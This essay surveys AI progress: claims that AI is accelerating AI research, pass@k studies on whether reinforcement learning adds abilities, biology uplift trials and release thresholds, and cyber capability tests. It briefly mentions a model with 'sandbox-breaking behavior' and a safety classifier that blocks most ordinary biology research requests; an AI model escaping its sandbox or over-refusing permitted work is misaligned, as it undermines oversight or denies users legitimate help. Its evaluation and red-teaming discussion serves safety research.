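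Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to increase researchers' effective labor to double the pace of progress. If growth in computing power and better methods each provided half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving methods also requires experiments, which take compute as well as labor. In a simple model that gives labor and experiments equal weight, tripling the rate of improvement takes 3², or nine, times as much effective labor. Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find.

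Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. This matches Cotra's figure, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling.

Readers can't check METR's attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that explaining what drove the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

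The public scores have other plausible explanations. Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which may have caused a one-time jump. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well.

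A few data points can't easily separate these cases. The new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. If progress had been 1.4 times as fast as before, it would have added about 21 points in a year, and a jump of 8 points would make up the rest. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but Anthropic removed the main reasons.

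The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have sped up progress at OpenAI first and at Anthropic later. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they had one of about the same size. On this account, each company doubled its own speed once, rather than the whole frontier doubling its speed twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI research assistants, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

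This is a serious alternative. Anthropic had released a reasoning model by early 2025, before its trend changed, but a company can sell a reasoning model long before it trains one at large scale. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule it out either, since Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. Rodriguez says a single breakthrough could have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. Yet by nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted, with no help from capable agents.

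METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist had not seen, and still attributed most of the current pace to AI assistance. The two explanations are compatible, since reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration in 2025 and AI assistance could have sustained it in 2026.

A late switch to reinforcement learning should change the pace of improvement once and then leave it steady, whereas AI assistance should keep increasing the pace as the models improve. Anthropic's pretraining losses would also help distinguish the two explanations. If the losses began falling faster in late 2025, reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation. If they stayed nearly flat, as OpenAI's did before GPT-5.3, nostalgebraist's case becomes much stronger.

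## Testing whether training adds abilities or draws out existing ones

Jakub Pachocki theorizes that pretraining creates a model's abilities and reinforcement learning draws them out. Researchers can test this by giving the base model many attempts at problems the model can solve after reinforcement learning. If the base model occasionally solves them, reinforcement learning probably made an existing ability more reliable. If it never does, reinforcement learning may have added a new one.

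Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. The trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better in ordinary use. But training eliminated the rare successes on the second problem, so the base model overtakes the trained one when both get 14 attempts at each problem.

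### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossing in real models. They compared open models before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They also tested programming and visual mathematics, where the starting models had already had some post-training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models matched them within tens or hundreds of attempts and then did better. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

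The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems:

| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After update 150, pass@1 rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. The model was increasingly learning the specific problems it trained on, so a larger training set might have reduced the narrowing. The narrowing came later on 500 problems from MATH, where pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% by update 150, then fell to 95.4% by update 450.

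A distilled model, by contrast, scored higher than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given, probably because a teacher's solutions can contain methods that the student never produces on its own.

Some problems that a model appears to learn to solve through training are ones it could already solve some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing the most probable next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model solved them in 23.5% of attempts on average, and it solved every one at least once within 64 attempts per problem.

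### Longer training

Those training runs may have been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve if training continues long enough. Their method, ProRL, tries to prevent entropy collapse and periodically replaces the reference model so that training can run for thousands of updates.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared two ProRL models with their starting model, using up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Four of the researchers had worked on ProRL. Across 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. It also failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved.

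Results varied a lot between tasks. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL raised the success rate for a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the models from before and after training both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, the first ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. One was BoxNet, in which a model plans how to move colored boxes to their targets.

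Longer training therefore seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks but narrow it on more of them. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison measures only the effect of further reinforcement learning on a model that could already reason. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of updates and that performance eventually began to decline.

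### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. They tested this with made-up operations on strings of letters. If g doubles the last letter of a string and f reverses the string, then f(g("cat")) is "ttac". Their model first learned the operations separately through next-token prediction.

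Yuan and colleagues report that a model learned to combine operations through reinforcement learning on simple combinations, but not on single operations. The skill carried over to harder combinations, and to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had neither effect. The researchers think base models catch up only on tasks where their pass@k is already decent.

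Other experiments mostly support the view that models need training problems that require combining skills to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers chained pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

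Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5). After training, the model solved puzzles with more numbers and used arrangements of operations that were not in its training data.

There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models new basic steps. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models previously trained only on forward reasoning learned to extend it from problems of 2–5 steps to problems of 6–9 steps. They made essentially no progress on problems that required working backward. *OMEGA* likewise reports accuracy near zero in most settings where a problem required a new strategy.

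Whether a new combination of skills counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Long division uses only multiplication and subtraction, but a child who learns it can do something they couldn't do before.

### A curriculum with a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models on the problems from which they ordinarily learn nothing. They used five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They chose 20 problems, 10 that the model could barely solve and 10 slightly too hard for it, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

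With only about 60 worked solutions, average pass@256 on AIME and MATH problems rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This shows that a developer can get past the base model's limits with few examples when a stronger teacher is available. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find the missing ideas on its own, because the teacher supplied them.

### The Berkeley experiments

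The most detailed evidence comes from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a true base model, and Google's Gemma-3-12B, which had already been instruction-tuned, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run generated about 1.6 million rollouts over 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The researchers then sampled 1,024 answers to every test question. The table gives percentages before and after training.

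| Test | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
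| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Pass@1024 fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons, as Yue and colleagues would predict. It rose sharply on BoxNet, where both models had low scores before training, even though the training contained no puzzles of that kind. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet rose while its pass@1 fell, because it solved more of the puzzles at least once but was less reliable on those it could already solve.

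The training data mattered too. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, pass@1024 on BoxNet reached 67%. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, pass@1 rose to 31.6% but pass@1024 fell to 60.5%.

Training improved results on some individual problems and worsened them on others. Gemma failed one BoxNet puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before training, and solved it 749 times afterwards. Qwen solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts before training. After training on mathematics and code, it never solved the problem, because every program it wrote was too slow.

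### Training as a change in strategy

Cheng and colleagues also examined which strategies Qwen used, such as simplifying a formula or searching through every case. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before mathematics training and another 16 after it, then had GPT-5.6 Luna group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming problem, the original model used three methods, and the trained model used the most common of those three in all 16 answers.

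12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the original model's 16 answers to that question. The original model may already have been able to use these strategies, since one it uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases. A second batch of 16 answers from the original model would also contain some strategies absent from the first, and the 12.7% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the second batch used them.

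Cheng and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on a problem changes the probabilities of the strategies, and the change spreads to similar problems:

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',\,x_i)}$$

Here z is a strategy, x′ is a new problem and the x_i are the training problems. π₀ and π_t are the probabilities before and after training, and c measures how similar the model's internal representations of two problems are.

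Training on one problem can help a model with some new problems and hurt it with others. Suppose a model uses algebra 20% of the time and exhaustive search 80% of the time, and training on one problem changes this to 60% and 40%. For a new problem with a similarity of 0.5, the formula gives algebra 38% and search 62%. If only algebra works on the new problem, the model's chance of choosing the right method rises from 20% to 38%. If only search works, that chance falls from 80% to 62%.

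Reweighting can also raise pass@1024 without adding any strategies. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.02% to 0.5%, its pass@1024 rises from 19% to 99%. This could explain the BoxNet results, and it fits the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, in which training made some very rare moves common. But the reweighting model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't rule out that training also created new ones.

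### Transfer and forgetting

Mathematics training also changed performance on unrelated tests, often in opposite directions for the two models:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
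| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0% | 66.3% | 77.1% | 75.9% |

Some of the losses come from changes in habit. In one ToolUse example, the original Qwen made a single correct call. The trained version made the same call, but then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the call, so the test marked it wrong.

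Fine-tuning on 40,000 worked solutions caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen on 10 of them. Both scored 0% on a yes-or-no test of factual accuracy, which suggests they had stopped answering in the required form. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times higher. But Qwen scored 63% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning, compared with 33% after reinforcement learning, so a developer may still prefer fine-tuning for a specialist model.

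### How much a high pass@k proves

Lucky guesses make pass@k hard to interpret. On a question with four options, blind guessing finds the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time, so Qwen's 100% on GPQA Diamond is almost no evidence of scientific knowledge. AIME has the same problem, since 1,024 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the correct answer 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The crossing also appeared in programming, where guessing rarely passes the tests. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole effect, but it can inflate a base model's score.

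Small samples are another problem. Qwen's falling score on AIME 2024 and rising score on AIME 2025 each came from two questions. On three of those four questions, the more successful version was correct in only one to three of 1,024 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024, so a second test could easily have reversed these results.

The evidence also comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems with a single answer. Frontier developers train larger models on more varied tasks and for much longer. Yue and colleagues suggested that multi-turn training might overcome the limit they found, and the agents that Zhu and colleagues trained did outperform their starting models with any number of attempts up to 128.

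With enough attempts, a model that picked tokens at random would write a correct proof. Any claim that the base model "could already do it" therefore needs to specify how many attempts the model gets. If the success rate is one in a million, a 95% chance of success takes about 3 million attempts. At one cent each, those attempts would cost $30,000, and someone would still have to identify the correct answer. This may be affordable for a theorem that Lean can check, but it is useless for medical advice, which Lean can't check.

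Long tasks widen the gap between the base model and the trained model. If a job has ten steps and the base model gets each right 1% of the time, it will finish on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will finish about 35% of the time. Even if training only drew out an existing ability to do each step, the trained model can do a job that the base model in practice cannot.

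### Forecasting progress and testing models before release

If training mostly draws out existing abilities, developers can forecast its benefits by sampling the base model first. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, the base model's pass@256 on new problems was 69%, while pass@1 after training was 28%. Better training methods could therefore still bring large gains without adding abilities. Once that gap closed, further progress would need better pretraining or a stronger teacher.

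If training can also build new combinations, the base model's pass@k does not limit what training can achieve, and progress depends more on whether developers can supply harder tasks. Sampling from the base model seems to predict the results of training reasonably well where the model already solves most problems, but poorly where it solves few. On BoxNet, for example, Qwen exceeded its original 34% by 33 points after training.

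Safety testers need to consider both possibilities. If abilities already exist in the base model, a dangerous one may show up only rarely, or may have disappeared from the finished model but be easy to recover. Testers should then sample the base model many times as well, and try fine-tuning the finished one. This matters most when a developer releases the weights, because outsiders can do the same. If training adds abilities, testers have to repeat their work after each major stage, because a clean result from an earlier version is out of date. They should also retest refusals, since Qwen became worse at refusing harmful requests after training only on mathematics.

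The number of attempts in a test should reflect how many a misuser could make. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 0.29%. At that rate, someone with an automatic way to check answers would succeed within 1,000 attempts about 94% of the time. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

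## Assessing what the gains mean for biological risk

A higher score on a biology test doesn't by itself mean that a model makes an attack more likely. An assessor has to establish three claims: the model knows more, people who use it do better at the relevant work, and their better performance makes serious harm more likely. Researchers call the improvement in people's performance "uplift" and usually measure it against people who have only the internet, because an attacker would have that anyway.

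| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert question sets | The model has the knowledge | Whether a person could use it |
| Written plans and computer tasks | People do better on paper | Whether they could carry out the work |
| Controlled laboratory trials | People do better at the bench | Whether anyone would attempt an attack and manage everything else it requires |

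### Questions for virologists

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to measure troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of its 322 questions, while the latest models score 55% to 61%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of experts on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

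Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking out exactly the true ones. This scoring magnifies differences in accuracy. On a question with seven statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get the question right 21% of the time, while someone who judges each correctly 92% of the time will get it right 56% of the time.

The test has also changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 release with 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Beam's developers used only the other 107, so their results aren't comparable with scores on the full test.

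### Computer tasks and written plans

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use models' knowledge. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with models and with the internet alone. Another 47, who could program, typically did one long computer task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

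Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. But models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities.

This is strong evidence of uplift on paper, although ten people is a small group for the written questions. Most of the tasks also had a known answer, which a novice could copy from a model without understanding it.

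Plans graded by experts come closer to real work. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in 2025 trials when novices had help with a task about acquiring biological weapons. However, earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group of five, one unusually able person who scores 80% instead of 40% raises the average by 8 points.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes some results from a more advanced exercise that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Participants worked on one of two scenarios, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how novel its ideas were and misjudged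 which technical details mattered.

Most participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. That is their opinion, and the graders' figure of 15 days is an estimate. A group working without the model would have provided a direct comparison.

### The laboratory trial

Laboratory trials are rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure, either with o1 and the internet or with the internet alone. The study was too small to give statistically significant results.

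The largest public trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), run by the nonprofit Active Site. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

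The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods, and had to work out for themselves which equipment and materials to use. Participants could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended.

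The five tasks used a harmless virus to model parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The other two tasks tested measurement skills. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
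|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large for the models if they made no real difference. Four people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five without, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure, but it couldn't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything between a large reduction in the success rate and a rise from 6.6% to about 17%.

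The models did seem to help with parts of the work. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The significant result in the table is less convincing than it looks, because it leaves out 25 people who missed too many sessions and is one of several comparisons.

In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

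The trial's main weakness is low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core tasks, but the actual rates were far lower. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

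Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial's result gives some confidence that the models had no large effect. That seems right, but two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

The trial also shows why question sets aren't enough to assess biological risk. Participants could use o3, which had outscored 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions, but it didn't measurably help them complete the core tasks.

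### Whether the result still holds for newer models

The effect may have been weak because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access to them never uploaded a photograph.

Wrong advice was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. According to the original records, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

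But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If better advice had led all 60 people who reached this stage to choose correctly, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

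The null result is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026. A repeat of the trial could well find more uplift, but nobody can infer how much from benchmark scores. As of November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

### From better laboratory work to serious harm

Even a large effect in a trial wouldn't show how much more likely an attack becomes. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that help with some steps leaves the overall odds extremely low, because many steps must all succeed. Seven steps with a 50% chance each, for example, will all succeed less than 1% of the time.

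The same arithmetic means that modest help can also be important. If a model made each of those seven steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 9%. If it helped with only two of them, the chance would rise to 1.6%. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on whether models help throughout or only with reading and planning, and the trial covered only a few steps.

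The risk also depends on how many people would attempt a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes successful attacks as exceedingly rare, partly because people with the motive seldom have the expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI could supply that expertise. The concern is reasonable, but researchers have no AI-enabled attacks from which to estimate the risk.

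### How developers set thresholds

Developers have to make release decisions without that evidence, so they define levels of capability that require safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, which cover biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model has Critical capability if it could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

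Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. According to the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections, called ASL-3. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published the following February didn't show significant uplift,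 so it wouldn't have triggered any safeguards if Anthropic had waited for that kind of evidence.

This caution hinders legitimate research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to approved organizations. Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

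Anthropic has been trying to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August. False alarms are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. If 10 in a million biology requests are malicious and a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, it will block about 20,000 harmless requests. Cutting that number by 85% would still leave about 3,000, or 300 for every malicious request.

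### The judgment on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has become less certain that its models fall short of CB-2. It called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it held its decision on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an August update to the novel-weapons threshold, so decisions made before and after the update may not use quite the same standard.

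In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed because the results were only modestly better than those of earlier models. But he wanted to know how much higher they would have had to be to change the decision. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' present weaknesses, and doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning of the resulting jump in capability.

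Small tests are particularly likely to miss a new way of using a model that makes it far more dangerous. If only one person in 20 would think of it, a test with 16 participants would have a 44% chance of including nobody who did. Once thousands of people have access to the model, someone will almost certainly think of it.

The best answer to Mowshowitz is to make safety depend less on detecting the jump. In METR's post, a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, and running trials about every six months to check the faster tests that companies use for each release. If a trial finds a problem, a company that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with biology safeguards, so the public wouldn't have had unrestricted access to any capability that the tests had missed.

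This answer is much weaker for models with downloadable weights, because developers can't recall them. Trials are also slow compared with model releases. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. A trial with novices also provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns expert work, and METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run.

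Mowshowitz's doubt is therefore strongest for novel weapons, where the possible harm is greatest and the evidence is mainly small exercises and expert opinion. Companies could at least state before each test which results would make them treat the threshold as crossed.

### What reasoning training contributed

None of these studies shows how much of the risk comes from reasoning training, because none compares the same model before and after it. The pilot study compared using o1 with using no model. In the Active Site trial, participants could switch freely between reasoning models and ordinary ones such as GPT-4.5.

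The indirect evidence is mixed. On GPQA Diamond, o1's lead over GPT-4o was much smaller in biology than in physics. Reasoning training may help more on the VCT's troubleshooting questions, because they require working out what went wrong as well as recalling facts. This could be tested fairly cheaply by giving the VCT to both GPT-4o and o3, which reportedly share a base model, without tools and with several limits on thinking time. Better base models are another likely cause of improvement in the models of late 2026.

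Measuring the effect on people would take a trial in which one group uses a reasoning model, one uses the same model before reasoning training, and one uses only the internet. METR says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place. But if completion rates stayed as low as in 2025, each group would probably need hundreds of people.

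## Assessing what the gains mean for cyber attack and defence

A language model can carry out most of a cyber attack by itself, because the work happens on computers, whereas it can't grow cells in a laboratory. Testers can therefore measure what a model does alone, without recruiting novices to use it. It is much harder to tell whether a model that breaks into a simulated company could break into a real one.

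### Why cyber skill rose with coding skill

Looking for security flaws is much like debugging. A model reads unfamiliar code, guesses where the code might fail, writes a small program to test the guess and tries again. The results are easy to check, because the agent either reached a protected file or it didn't. The tools are digital, so developers can run thousands of identical copies of a practice network. Persistence also helps, since an attacker can fail many times and may need to succeed only once. Zhu and colleagues found that multi-turn training mainly made agents better at recovering from errors, a skill especially useful for this work.

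The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sees cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A model can therefore become better at cyber attacks without any training on them.

AISI tracks this skill with a cyber version of METR's time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI put the doubling time since the first reasoning models at 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, and that later models exceeded that trend. The timing suggests that reasoning training contributed, but base models and harnesses were changing too. The February estimate came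 from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens, and AISI has since shown that raising such limits changes both the measured skill and the apparent speed of progress.

### From short exercises to simulated companies

The shortest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each exercise tests only a few skills, though, and the agent can count on there being a planted weakness to find.

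Other tests require models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, compared two OpenAI models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its FrontierCyber test uses real systems, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including planning and recovering from failures.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
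|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

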